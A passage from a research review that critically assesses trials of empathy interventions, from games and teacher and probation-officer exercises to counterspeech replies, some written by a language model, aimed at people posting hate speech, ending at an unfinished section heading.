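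Playing the game increased warmth towards the poor by 7 points among participants below the poverty line and by 0.1 points among everyone else. The difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance, but if it is real, the game mainly affected people who already knew what poverty is like.

The evidence that playing *Spent* can lead people to blame the poor comes from a second experiment, in which 47 students at an Ivy League university played either *Spent* or a game about recycling in Cairo. The two groups had similar attitudes to the poor overall, but among students who doubted that society rewards merit, those who played *Spent* felt less warmly towards the poor and saw poverty as more controllable. Dividing so small a sample by both game and belief means that a few unusual people could produce this pattern. The questionnaire on merit was also unreliable in this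 sample. Roussos and Dovidio call for a larger replication, but in their general discussion they present it as a finding that playing led people to see poverty as controllable.

A larger experiment did not support the theory. *Experiencing poverty in an online simulation* (Hernández-Ramos et al., 2019) compared *Spent* with *Free Rice*, a quiz in which correct answers earn rice for hungry people. After 15 minutes, the two groups (193 students in total) did not differ in how much they blamed poverty on individuals or on society, but *Spent* players were somewhat more supportive of policies such as a higher minimum wage.

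This experiment also measured charitable giving and petition signing. Each student received ten one-dollar bills and, alone behind a screen, could leave any of them for a local charity. The researchers could record each gift because the envelopes carried hidden participant numbers. *Spent* players gave about 0.3 standard deviations more, which was just short of significance (p = 0.056). But only 23% of them said they had signed an online petition to raise the minimum wage, compared with 41% of the quiz players. The petition figures are self-reported, so only the donations are a direct measure of behaviour.

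*Spent* players may have wanted to help poor people directly rather than through politics, since the game ends with a request for a donation. The quiz may also have made its players more willing to do a quick good deed online, because they had just spent 15 minutes clicking to earn rice. The game would have looked like a modest success in a study that measured only donations, but would have seemed to backfire in one that measured only petitions.

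Some evidence suggests that *Spent* can change attitudes for months. Hernández-Ramos and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacy students still reported more empathy for poor people nine months after playing. In *Shifting attributions for poverty motivates opposition to inequality and enhances egalitarianism* (2020), Piff and colleagues found that players were more aware of the circumstances that cause poverty, and less accepting of inequality, than a control group. They reported effects up to five months later. This evidence is stronger than that from the 47 students, and it suggests that a game can offer choices without making players blame the poor. However, the gains are mostly in beliefs, and the donations recorded in the 2019 experiment were made within minutes of playing.

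### Practising empathy on aliens

*Spent* and the Hungarian game take minutes to play and are each meant to change players' views of one group. *Crystals of Kaydor*, an iPad game from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is meant to train a general skill over two weeks. The player controls a robot that has crashed on an alien planet and needs the inhabitants' help to get home. To win their trust, the player must identify emotions from their faces, judge how strong the emotions are and respond with a suitable expression. The player also runs errands, such as finding missing birthday presents.

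Kral, Stodola and colleagues (2018), in *Neural correlates of video game empathy training in adolescents*, randomly assigned adolescents aged 11 to 14 to play *Crystals* or *Bastion*, a commercial adventure game. *Bastion* was a good active control because both groups had a story to follow and a game to play every day. The final analysis included 34 *Crystals* players, who spent about three and a half hours playing, and 40 *Bastion* players.

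Before and after the two weeks, participants watched videos of young people talking about emotional events, such as the death of a grandparent. They rated how each speaker felt from moment to moment, and the researchers compared these ratings with the speaker's own. This tested cognitive empathy directly, which few of the VR studies did.

The *Crystals* players' average score fell by 0.03 points while the *Bastion* players' rose by 0.03, a difference that was not significant. The upper end of the 95% interval is a 0.05-point advantage for *Crystals*, an effect size of about 0.2, so a moderate or large benefit is unlikely. The groups did not differ in self-reported concern for others either.

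The brain scan results were more mixed. After two weeks, resting activity in two regions associated with perspective-taking was more closely linked in the *Crystals* group than in the *Bastion* group, but activity in three regions during the video test did not differ between the groups. *Crystals* players whose accuracy improved also tended to show stronger links between regions that help to control emotion. However, some adolescents improve and others get worse in any group, and the game did not raise accuracy on average. Kral and colleagues call the brain changes "behaviorally-relevant", but the study gives parents no reason to choose *Crystals* over *Bastion* to make a child more considerate.

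The researchers think the game was too easy. Players identified 90% of the aliens' emotions correctly, which left them little to learn. A harder version might do better, but researchers would still have to show that reading faces more accurately makes adolescents kinder.

Other games let players practise helping. Kral and colleagues cite experiments by Greitemeyer and Osswald in which people who had just played *Lemmings*, a puzzle game about guiding small creatures to safety, were more helpful than those who had played other games. One test was whether they picked up pencils the experimenter had spilled. This test measured real behaviour, but only moments after the game ended.

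A 2026 University of Oregon study, *Empathy in action*, tried a similar idea in VR. Sixty-four adults spent about 15 minutes helping a boy find his lost dog. Surveys before and after the game showed that their altruism scores rose while their self-reported empathy fell. The fall in empathy suggests that participants were not simply giving the most flattering answers. However, a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the game's effect, and the altruism score measured only willingness to help, so the study provides no evidence about how participants treated anyone.

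The same paper summarises a 2020 review by Saleme and colleagues of 11 programmes that used games to teach children and adolescents social skills. The results were mixed. Observed behaviour, such as cooperation, was most likely to improve when the games included practice and feedback in realistic situations. This pattern fits the poor result for *Crystals*, in which players practised with cartoon aliens.

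### A letter to the president

Claire Adida, Adeline Lo and Melina Platas (2018), in *Perspective taking can promote short-term inclusionary behavior toward Syrian refugees*, surveyed more than 5,000 Americans in the weeks before the 2016 presidential election. They asked some participants to imagine being refugees fleeing a war-torn country, and to write down what they would carry, where they would go and what they would find hardest. This imagine-self exercise takes a few minutes and needs only a text box.

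Participants could then write an anonymous letter to the next president in support of refugees. The exercise raised the share who did so by two to five percentage points. The effect was strongest among Democrats but also appeared among Republicans. A message with information about refugees had no significant effect.

Writing a letter takes more effort than ticking a box, so this is better evidence than most results from online exercises. But participants wrote the letters during the session, when prompted by the researchers, and it took them little time. The exercise did not change attitudes to refugees, and its effect on letter-writing had disappeared by the follow-up. It seems to have briefly prompted people to act on opinions they already had. The Hungarian trial found a change in attitudes but has no record of action, so neither exercise has been shown to produce a lasting change in behaviour.

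Conversations between people have changed attitudes for longer. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported three preregistered field experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the immigration experiment, the effect lasted at least four months, compared with about one month in Hungary and only a short-run effect from the refugee letters. The effect was small, at about 0.08, roughly half the Hungarian follow-up estimate, but the much larger sample made it possible to distinguish it from zero. The outcomes were survey answers, so they don't show that voters treated anyone better either. The experiments also give a clue about what makes a change last. Attitudes did not change when canvassers only presented arguments, but did when canvasser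 and voter also told each other about their own experiences and the canvasser listened without judging.

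## Short online exercises for teachers, probation officers and employees

The researchers who tested games and letter-writing exercises rarely recorded how participants treated other people in the following weeks, because tracking daily life is expensive. The psychologist Jason Okonofua and several colleagues avoided most of that expense by recruiting people whose jobs already leave a record. American schools log every suspension, and probation departments log who is back in jail. If a short exercise makes teachers or probation officers more understanding, the change should appear in these records over many months.

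The first school trial found that the exercise halved suspensions. A second trial, with twice as many teachers, found a much smaller overall difference that could be due to chance, but a clearer benefit for Black and Hispanic students.

### What the teachers read and wrote

The "empathic-mindset" exercise is for middle school teachers, whose students are roughly 11 to 14 years old. It consists of a 45-minute online session in the autumn and a 25-minute one about two months later. Teachers first read an article about why students misbehave. It explains that puberty makes adolescents insecure and that worry about unfair treatment can make them overreact or lose interest. The teachers also read stories from students. In one, a teacher uses a detention to ask a student what happened and listens to the answer.

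Teachers then describe how they maintain good relationships with students who misbehave, and write a letter of advice to a new teacher. The researchers tell them their answers will help train others. This treats the teachers as experts rather than people who need correcting, and it relies on people's tendency to adopt ideas they argue for in their own words.

Teachers are asked to find out how a student sees things, so the exercise aims at cognitive rather than emotional empathy. They don't have to share the student's feelings, agree with the student or stop punishing bad behaviour. Teachers in the active control group did an exercise of similar length and format about using technology in the classroom.

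Okonofua, Goyer and colleagues (2022) explain in *A scalable empathic-mindset intervention reduces group disparities in school suspensions* why they expect the exercise to help Black students in particular. American schools suspend Black students nearly four times as often as white students. A teacher who half expects trouble from a Black boy may see two minor incidents as a pattern. The boy, who half expects unfair treatment, may respond sullenly, which seems to confirm the teacher's suspicion. The exercise tries to "sideline" the teacher's stereotype rather than change it. It reminds the teacher of the professional goal of helping students grow, which acting on the stereotype would undermine.

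This approach makes sense because the effects of most attempts to reduce implicit bias have faded quickly. But Okonofua goes further in Learning Forward's *A new way of thinking about reducing racial disparities in discipline* (2024), writing that research shows building empathy is more effective than trying to reduce bias directly. None of the school trials compared the two approaches, and according to the 2022 paper, nobody had yet tested whether reducing bias affects school discipline.

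### The first trial

*Brief intervention to encourage empathic discipline cuts suspension rates in half* (Okonofua, Paunesku and Walton, 2016) begins with two small experiments. In one, 39 teachers read a short article in favour of either good relationships or punishment, then wrote how they would respond to a disruptive boy. Those who had read about relationships proposed fewer punishments per incident (0.79 against 1.28), but the comparison group had just read that punishment is essential, which may have made them harsher than usual. In the other, 302 college students imagined being a middle school student who kept leaving their seat to throw things away. They said they would have far more respect for a teacher who moved the wastebasket closer than for one who gave them detention.

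The field trial involved 31 maths teachers at five Californian schools and 1,682 of their students. Over the school year, the schools suspended 9.6% of the control teachers' students and 4.8% of the students whose teachers had done the empathy exercise, according to the paper's abstract (the main text gives 9.8% and 4.6%). The difference remained significant after adjustment for students' race, gender and earlier suspensions (P = 0.018). Among students who had been suspended before, the rate was 51.2% in the control group and 29.4% in the empathy group. Those in the empathy group also rated their teachers as more respectful (4.70 against 3.85 on a six-point scale), but ratings across all students did not differ significantly between the groups.

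Students can be suspended for behaviour in any lesson, in a corridor or on the bus. At the one school that recorded who reported each student, only 7.4% of reports came from the maths teachers in the trial, so the exercise could not have halved suspensions directly even if it had stopped those teachers from reporting anyone. Okonofua and colleagues found that the benefit remained when they left out the maths teachers' reports. They conclude that a good relationship with one teacher improved students' behaviour throughout the school. If they are wrong, the most likely explanation for the difference in suspensions is that the two groups of students differed by chance.

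### The second trial

The 2022 trial took place in 20 schools in one large district in the south-eastern United States. The researchers randomly assigned 30 maths teachers to the empathy exercise and 36 to the technology exercise. Most teachers completed only the first session. The table shows the share of their 5,822 students who received at least one suspension that year, and the results of two follow-up analyses a year later.

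| Students | Empathy exercise | Control | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 16.8% | 19.2% | 0.130 |
| Black and Hispanic students | 20.8% | 26.5% | 0.005 |
| Other students | 14.9% | 15.9% | 0.584 |
| In-school suspensions only | 9.4% | 14.2% | 0.001 |
| Out-of-school suspensions only | 9.3% | 10.1% | 0.553 |
| Same students, next year | 16.7% | 20.9% | 0.040 |
| The teachers' new students, next year | 20.2% | 19.7% | 0.754 |

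The overall reduction in the share of students suspended was 2.4 percentage points, about half as large as in California. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 5.5-point reduction to a 0.7-point increase, so the trial did not establish that the exercise reduced suspensions overall.

Okonofua and colleagues give more prominence to an analysis that adds over 7,000 students whose teachers had not taken part. In this larger model, the difference between the two randomly assigned groups grows to 3.1 points and falls just short of significance (P = 0.051). The model also shows a clear advantage over the added students, 22.6% of whom were suspended. But that comparison is between teachers who volunteered and teachers who did not, and the volunteers tended to be more experienced and to have had fewer suspensions among their students the year before.

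The result for Black and Hispanic students is stronger. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that these students would benefit most, and the exercise reduced the gap between them and other students from 10.6 to 5.9 percentage points. It lowered suspension rates by nearly the same amount for Black students (36.4% to 30.7%) and Hispanic students (16.7% to 11.4%). Two details weaken the preregistration slightly. The team decided to combine Black and Hispanic students in later amendments, because both groups had high suspension rates the year before. The paper also dates the plan to December 2019, about 18 months after the school year ended. If the team filed it then, its value depends on whether anyone had already analysed the records.

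Only in-school suspensions fell. These are usually for defiance and other offences that depend on a teacher's judgement. Out-of-school suspensions are mostly for fights, weapons and similar offences, where a teacher's attitude matters less. The district also restricted out-of-school suspensions for minor offences, which left fewer for the exercise to prevent.

Other results came from analyses the team had not preregistered. The exercise seemed to help students with one earlier suspension (30.7% against 41.0%) but not those with none or several. It also appeared to reduce suspensions among students with disabilities from 23.7% to 13.7%, below the 17.0% rate for students without disabilities. Only about 6% of the students had a disability, so chance probably exaggerated that effect.

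The What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's service for assessing education research, reviewed the same trial in *A scalable empathic-mindset intervention reduces group disparities in school suspensions* (2024). The reviewers gave the trial their second-highest rating for study design, "meets WWC standards with reservations". They treat the overall comparison of 16.8% with 19.2% as the main finding and mark it as not significant. They list the results for Black and Hispanic students and for in-school suspensions as significant, but as supplemental findings. The review therefore gives a more cautious account than the paper's abstract, which leads with the 45% reduction in the racial gap.

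### Counting teachers instead of students

The difference of 2.4 points was not statistically significant because the trial used clustered randomisation. Researchers randomly assigned each teacher to one of the two exercises, and all of that teacher's students went into the same group. If they had assigned students individually, a difference of this size among 5,822 students would normally have been significant.

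Students who share a teacher tend to have similar outcomes for reasons unrelated to the exercise. If two groups of friends in one class fall out and the school suspends ten of them, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Statisticians describe this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups rather than within them. They then calculate how much information the grouping costs:

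- Students per teacher: 5,822 / 66 ≈ 88
- Loss of information if the correlation is 0.02: 1 + (88 − 1) × 0.02 ≈ 2.7
- Equivalent number of unrelated students: 5,822 / 2.7 ≈ 2,100

The 0.02 is an assumption, but the paper's margin of error implies a similar total, about 2,300. Adding more students per teacher would not have helped much. With a correlation of 0.02, even an unlimited number of students from 66 teachers would provide only as much information as 66 / 0.02 = 3,300 unrelated students. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 2.4 points, a trial needs the equivalent of about 8,000 unrelated students, or roughly 240 teachers.

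The first trial had only 31 teachers. If its two groups were roughly equal in size, about 120 students were suspended in total, so a few unusually troubled classes in the control group could explain much of the difference. Okonofua and colleagues allowed for students sharing a teacher in their analysis, but the usual methods tend to understate uncertainty when there are so few teachers. The second trial's smaller estimate is therefore the better guide to the overall effect.

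The racial gap is less vulnerable to this problem. Strict teachers and principals raise suspension rates for all their students, so much of their effect cancels out when researchers compare Black and Hispanic students with others who have the same teacher. But some teachers have a wider racial gap than others, and more of them could have ended up in the control group by chance.

### Whose behaviour lasted

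In the following school year, the researchers checked the records of 2,712 of the original students who were still at the district's middle schools. The difference in suspensions persisted for a second year, although 94% of these students no longer had the maths teacher from the trial. The schools suspended 16.7% of those whose maths teacher in the trial had done the empathy exercise and 20.9% of the others. Among Black and Hispanic students, the difference was 8.2 percentage points.

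The other analysis covered 2,000 new students of 48 teachers from the trial. The suspension rate was 20.2% for students whose teachers had done the empathy exercise and 19.7% for those whose teachers had done the technology exercise. The P-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 2.6 percentage points to an increase of 3.6. This interval excludes a benefit as large as the one for the original students, but just includes the first-year estimate, a reduction of 2.4 points. Black and Hispanic students may have benefited slightly, but that result was not statistically significant either.

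The result for new students is the most relevant to whether an empathy exercise can permanently change how people treat others. A year after the teachers did the exercise, it had no detectable effect on the next group of adolescents they taught. The lasting change, if it is real, was in their earlier students, who had never seen the exercise.

Okonofua and colleagues think that adolescents are still learning what to expect from teachers, so a good year with one teacher can change how they behave with the next. Experienced teachers have settled beliefs about students in general and form new opinions only about each new class, so they may need to repeat the exercise every autumn. The paper describes an earlier experiment that makes lasting effects on students more plausible. A brief exercise to strengthen students' sense of belonging at the start of middle school reduced disciplinary reports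 about Black boys for seven years.

Chance could also produce this pattern. If the students in the empathy group happened to be better behaved from the start, they would have had fewer suspensions in both years even without the exercise, so the second year's result does not independently confirm the first. The difference disappeared among the new students, who were a fresh sample. The researchers adjusted for suspensions in the year before the trial, but one year's record is an imperfect measure of how likely a student is to get into trouble.

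Avoiding a suspension may also protect a student's reputation. In the control group, 56.1% of students suspended the previous year were suspended again, compared with 12.1% of the rest. If having a record caused that entire 44-point gap, the 3.5-point reduction among these 2,712 students in the first year would lower the second-year rate by about 1.5 points. That is at most about a third of the second-year reduction the researchers found.

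The team didn't preregister either follow-up analysis and added both after seeing the initial results. The difference between the two estimates, a reduction of 4.2 points and an increase of 0.5, also falls just short of statistical significance. The data therefore suggest but don't establish that the change lasted in students and not in teachers. A better test would give the exercise to some teachers every autumn, to others only once and to a third group never, then compare each year's new students.

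### No third school trial yet

Okonofua and Semko (2023) used the same 66 teachers and 5,822 students in *Through MTSS, Empathic Discipline Program Can Mitigate Racial Disparities in Suspension Rates*, so the paper does not describe a separate success. They write that the programme "meaningfully reduced" suspensions by 2.4 points, but do not mention that this result was not significant.

FORRT's *Brief intervention to encourage empathic discipline cuts suspension rates in half*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists only one replication, a student project from 2023. The student repeated the experiment in which people imagine being disciplined by a kind or a strict teacher, and again found that people say they would respect the kinder teacher more. This provides no evidence about suspensions, and no independent team appears to have published another trial of the exercise that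 measured them.

Okonofua is nevertheless extending the programme to more schools under the name "empathic instruction". In an interview with the education organisation TNTP, *How Can Empathy Disrupt Disparities in Student Discipline?*, Okonofua calls the results thrilling but says the exercise is "not a magic bullet". The expansion could provide the missing evidence if districts choose at random which schools start first.

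### Probation and parole officers

Okonofua's group also adapted the exercise for officers who supervise people on probation (serving a sentence in the community) or parole (released early from prison). The group tested it with 216 officers in a large American city, who together supervised about 20,500 people (Okonofua, Saadatian and colleagues, 2021, *A scalable empathic supervision intervention to mitigate recidivism from probation and parole*).

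*Empathic supervision intervention*, a review by the US Justice Department's evidence service, CrimeSolutions, describes the 30-minute session. Officers wrote about why they had chosen the job and read about the value of mutual respect. They also read about an officer who had abused his or her power, and rated how responsible all officers were for it. Then they read about a person on parole who had committed a crime, and rated how responsible all people on parole were for it. Most officers thought they were not responsible for a colleague's wrongdoing, which made it harder to justify blaming everyone on parole for one person's crime. The control group did a similar exercise about using technology to stay organised.

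Over the next ten months, the share of people in custody was 13% lower among those whose officers had done the empathy exercise than among the control officers' clients. This is a relative reduction, for example from 10% to 8.7%. After ten months, these officers were also still less inclined to blame the whole group. Unlike the school follow-up with new students, this trial suggests that a short exercise can change how the people who take it behave for most of a year.

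It is less clear what changed. The paper's abstract reports fewer violations of probation and parole rules and fewer people in custody, but CrimeSolutions reports no significant difference in violations. Officers have some say in whether a missed appointment leads to jail. If violations stayed the same while fewer people went to jail, officers may have become more lenient rather than their clients more law-abiding. That would still be a change in how officers treated people, but not a reduction in crime. The department supplied only monthly totals for each officer, so the researchers couldn't follow individuals to find out.

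In the university's press release, *When parole, probation officers choose empathy, returns to jail decline*, Anwar (2021) acknowledges that the study did not identify what kept people from reoffending but never mentions the control group, so readers could easily mistake the 13% for a simple fall over time. CrimeSolutions rates the programme as "Promising" based on this single trial.

### An hour of diversity training

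*The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) tested a more common kind of workplace course. It covered bias rather than empathy, but the researchers measured later behaviour unusually well. They invited 10,983 employees of a global company, and 3,016 began the training. The main groups learned how stereotypes affect decisions at work, took an Implicit Association Test on gender and careers, and practised ways to avoid stereotyping. The control group took a course in the same style on active listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak up. The researchers randomly assigned individual employees rather than whole groups, so they did not lose statistical precision to clustering.

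At the end of the hour, people who had taken the bias training expressed more support for women, were more willing to admit that they shared common biases, and said they would act more inclusively. These effects were small, about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations, but clearly significant.

The company then emailed everybody about three new programmes that had no apparent connection to the training. After three weeks, employees could choose up to five colleagues to mentor informally over coffee. After six weeks, they could nominate a colleague for recognition. After 14 weeks, they could offer to talk to a new employee, whom the email described as either a man or a woman. The training had no significant overall effect on how many women people chose or nominated, or on whether they favoured the male or the female newcomer. The coffee result rules out an increase of more than about one woman chosen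 for every 18 employees.

The training led women in the United States to send about one extra invitation to a woman for every five participants, mostly because they sought out senior colleagues. Minority employees in the United States also nominated more members of racial minorities for recognition, but white employees did not. The training therefore seems to have encouraged some of the people who face bias, while the men and white employees whom employers most want to influence behaved much as before.

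The control course taught active listening, which is arguably closer to empathy than a lesson on stereotypes is. If both courses made employees somewhat more considerate, comparing them would not reveal it. The study shows that an hour on bias did no better overall than an hour on listening, and that a questionnaire completed straight after a course is a poor guide to what employees do a few weeks later.

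### Ten weeks in a refugee camp

*The EmpaTeach intervention for reducing physical violence from teachers to students* (Fabbri, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2021) tested a programme that was longer and included more practice than an hour online. It took place in Nyarugusu, a camp in Tanzania for refugees from Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Teachers there often hit students, and some primary schools had as many as 200 students for each teacher. For ten weeks, groups of teachers met to do empathy exercises, learn to control their anger and practise other forms of discipline. They had weekly homework and received text messages reminding them of what they had learned.

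The team randomly assigned 14 of the camp's 27 schools to EmpaTeach and the other 13 to a waiting list. Two months after the programme ended, 48.6% of students in the EmpaTeach schools said a member of staff had used physical violence against them in the past week, compared with 53.0% in the waiting-list schools. The difference was not significant, and the researchers found no evidence of a benefit.

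Clustering limited this trial even more than the ones in American schools. When Fabbri and colleagues planned it, they calculated that they could reliably detect only a difference of about 19 percentage points, such as a fall from 50% to 31%. Set beside the other trials, the result looks less like a special failure:

| Trial | Randomly assigned | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2016 | 31 teachers | Students suspended during the year | About 50% lower |
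| South-eastern US, 2022 | 66 teachers | Students suspended during the year | 13% lower, not significant |
| Probation and parole, 2021 | 216 officers | People in custody, over ten months | 13% lower |
| Company training, 2019 | 3,016 employees | Women chosen for coffee, after three weeks | No difference |
| EmpaTeach, 2021 | 27 schools | Students reporting violence, after two months | 9% lower, not significant |

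The overall results of EmpaTeach and the larger American school trial are very similar. The 95% interval for EmpaTeach runs from a 20% reduction to a 2% increase, and the American trial's interval for suspensions runs from roughly a 29% reduction to a 4% increase. Both are compatible with a reduction of about a tenth and with no effect. Researchers describe EmpaTeach as ineffective and the American trial as a successful replication mainly because the American trial also found a significant benefit for the students it was most meant to help.

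In *Understanding why EmpaTeach did not reduce teachers' use of violence*, Fabbri, Powell-Jackson and colleagues (2023) did much more than Okonofua's group to find out what had happened in the classroom, using attendance records, surveys and unannounced visits. Teachers had taken part and adopted the recommended techniques, such as praise and clear classroom rules. But those who used more of these techniques did not use less violence, so they seem to have added the new methods to the old ones. The programme had deliberately avoided telling teachers not to hit students, because raising the subject would have required expert group leaders, whom the camp did not have.

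Teachers' empathy scores did not rise either after ten weeks of exercises, so EmpaTeach can't show whether more empathetic teachers hit students less. The American school trials also don't show whether empathy changed teachers' behaviour in class, because nobody visited the classrooms to see whether teachers who had done the exercise listened more when a student misbehaved.

Two other programmes have reduced teachers' violence, according to *Qualitative process evaluation of the EmpaTeach intervention to reduce teacher violence*. In Jamaica, the Irie Classroom Toolbox combined eight months of workshops on managing behaviour with support in the teacher's classroom over the same period. In Uganda, the Good School Toolkit involved students and administrators as well as teachers, and took 18 months to change how whole schools were run.

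## Empathy messages sent to people who post hate speech

Social media platforms keep a public, dated record of how people talk to and about each other every day, while schools and probation departments record only serious events, such as a suspension or a return to jail. Researchers can find people who have just insulted a minority, reply to some of them and track what they all post over the following weeks. Most of these people don't know they are in an experiment, so they have no reason to change what they post to please the researchers.

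Counterspeech means answering hateful posts instead of removing them. In a Twitter experiment published in 2021, a one-sentence appeal to empathy made people more likely to delete a racist post. The same research group later found a smaller effect on deletion and no clear effect on what people posted next. In 2024, another team tried empathy messages, some written by people and some by AI. The recipients deleted their posts less often than people who received no reply.

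### One sentence from a stranger

For *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment* (2021), Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues searched Twitter for English posts containing racial slurs and xenophobic terms. Software ranked the posts by their share of negative words. The researchers read them, starting with the most negative, and kept those that used a slur or attacked someone for being an immigrant or belonging to a minority. They left out retweets, apparent sarcasm and accounts that probably belonged to bots or children.

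The researchers randomly assigned 40% of the people who had posted hate speech to receive no reply and 20% to each of three replies. The empathy reply was a sentence such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this". The warning reminded people that their friends and family could see the post. The humorous reply was a picture of an animal with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting". Each reply was public and came within 24 hours from one of six accounts that the researchers ran by hand. The accounts had about 100 followers each and did not indicate the owner's gender, ethnicity or nationality.

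The analysis covered 1,350 people, including 259 in the empathy group and 538 in the group that received no reply. People in the empathy group were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete their original post than those who received no reply (effect size 0.21). They also sent an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks (effect size 0.10). Humour and warnings had smaller effects, none significant.

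The evidence on deletion is stronger than the evidence on later posts. Hangartner and colleagues tested six outcomes for each message, so they also calculated p-values adjusted for the higher chance of a false positive. The adjustment raised the p-value for deletion from 0.009 to 0.053 and the one for the number of later xenophobic tweets from 0.056 to 0.112. They had preregistered the share of a person's tweets that were xenophobic, not the number, and the share did not change significantly. A joint test of four outcomes does suggest that the empathy message had some effect (p = 0.017).

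Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, a summary from the research team's own institute, says that recipients posted "around one-third fewer" racist or xenophobic comments. If that third is the estimated reduction of 1.3 tweets, people usually posted about four in four weeks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7 fewer tweets to 0.1 more, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about two thirds to nothing. The standard deviation was about 13, so a few people must have posted far more than four, and the average depends heavily on which group those people happened to be in.

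### Which message did the work

About a year later, the group ran a larger experiment on Twitter users in the United States. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, compared three ways of getting an author to consider the people he or she had attacked:

- Perspective-taking asked the author to consider how hurtful the post would be to read as, for example, an Asian American.
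- Analogical perspective-taking asked the author to remember being attacked on Twitter, and said that members of the minority must feel the same way.
- Perspective-getting told the author that a friend or colleague from the minority had received tweets like this and that they hurt every time.

A fourth group received a message of disapproval, which said that people shouldn't use such language but did not ask the poster to consider the minority's point of view. Gennaro and colleagues included this message as a benchmark, to see what a polite public objection achieves on its own. A fifth group received no reply.

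The deletion result replicated, but the effect was smaller. Among the 2,102 people analysed, 8.7% of those who received any of the three perspective messages deleted their post, compared with 5.1% of those who received no reply (p = 0.003). The perspective-getting message, the closest to the 2021 empathy message, raised deletion by about 3.2 percentage points. This was less than half the earlier estimate and only just significant before correction for multiple tests.

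In the four weeks after the messages were sent, xenophobic tweets made up 0.3% of posts by people who received a perspective message and 0.6% of posts by people who received no reply. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.178). People who received the disapproval message also averaged 0.3%.

Analogical perspective-taking had the largest effect on deletion, at about 4.4 percentage points, but did not differ significantly from the other two perspective messages. It is unclear whether the appeal to the minority's feelings mattered. After the perspective messages, 8.7% of people deleted their post, compared with 6.6% after the disapproval message. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 percentage point lower with the perspective messages to 5 points higher. Public disapproval may therefore account for much of the effect.

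*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions and also did not identify empathy as especially effective. Replies that stated a plain opinion without insults, whether or not they were factual, were followed by the least hate. The replies were not randomly assigned, so calmer discussions may have attracted calmer replies.

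Few of the people who had posted hate speech showed remorse in public. Gennaro and colleagues read 418 answers to their messages and found 13 apologies. In another 180 answers, the user repeated the xenophobic content or attacked the account that had sent the message.

### Replies written by a language model

People who answer hate speech by hand soon tire of it, and the work exposes them to abuse. A language model can answer any number of posts and tailor each reply. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested whether tailoring helps. In June and July 2024 they found 2,664 people who had posted hateful messages on X (formerly Twitter) and randomly assigned each to receive no reply or one of four kinds of reply. The reply either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences, and it was either one of a few stock messages written by people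 or a message that Meta's Llama 3 model wrote for that post. The researchers checked each reply, sent it from an account that looked like an ordinary user's, and tracked these people for two weeks.

| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts afterwards | Change in average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Stock empathy message | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| AI empathy message | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
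| Stock warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| AI warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

After adjustment for differences between users, the stock warning reduced later hateful posts by about one per person compared with no reply. The AI warning did not reduce them, and its recipients posted 0.84 more hateful messages than those who got the stock warning. Toxicity rose by 2.8 percentage points more after the AI empathy message than after the stock empathy message. The AI empathy message also made people 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than no reply did.

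Bär and colleagues suggest that people recognise tailored AI text more easily than stock messages, and then feel deceived or resent empathy from a machine. A warning about social norms may also have little effect if it doesn't seem to come from a member of society. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not ask recipients whether they thought a machine had written the reply. The experiment also can't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of tailoring, because people wrote all the stock messages and the AI wrote all the tailored ones. A tailored reply explains what is wrong with the recipient's post, which could feel like a lecture whoever wrote it.

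The stock empathy message lowered deletion nearly as much as the AI-written one, so AI authorship can't explain the drop. The table compares the effect of empathy messages on deletion across the three experiments. The ranges are approximate and come from the published standard errors and p-values.

| Empathy message | Field period | Change in deletion, compared with no reply | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
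| Hangartner and colleagues | 2020–21 | +8.4 points | 2.0 to 14.8 |
| Gennaro and colleagues, perspective-getting | 2021–22 | +3.2 points | 0.0 to 6.4 |
| Bär and colleagues, stock message | 2024 | −2.6 points | −5.3 to 0.1 |
| Bär and colleagues, AI message | 2024 | −2.9 points | −5.6 to −0.2 |

The precision-weighted average for the three human-written messages is an increase of about half a point, which is not significant. But the results differ by more than chance would normally produce, so the average does not describe any of them well. Bär and colleagues think the platform changed. X had become more hostile by 2024, and people may have expected fewer consequences for what they posted. The people posting may also have been different. The search terms in 2024 included "zionist" and "terror", and the war in Gaza was under way, so more of the posts may have come from people defending a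 political position.

In the study by Bär and colleagues, tailored AI replies showed no advantage over stock sentences and may have been worse, but "backfire" is too strong a word for this evidence. Four of the 18 main comparisons were significant, with p-values between 0.022 and 0.048, and none of the four would remain significant under the correction that Hangartner and colleagues used. The AI empathy group also posted fewer hateful messages than the group that received no reply, though the difference was not significant.

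For *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (2023), Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues posted 753 automatic AI replies under Polish tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees. Engagement with the tweets fell, by over 20% for those that already had at least ten views. A hateful post does less harm if fewer people share it, but engagement measures how other users reacted, so the fall is not evidence that the people who posted the tweets behaved better.

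*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 ways of using a language model to generate replies to toxic Reddit comments. Online workers rated replies as more persuasive when the model was given the conversation and some of the commenter's earlier comments. Several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. The raters had not written the toxic comments, so they could only judge what might persuade someone else.

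### A private conversation

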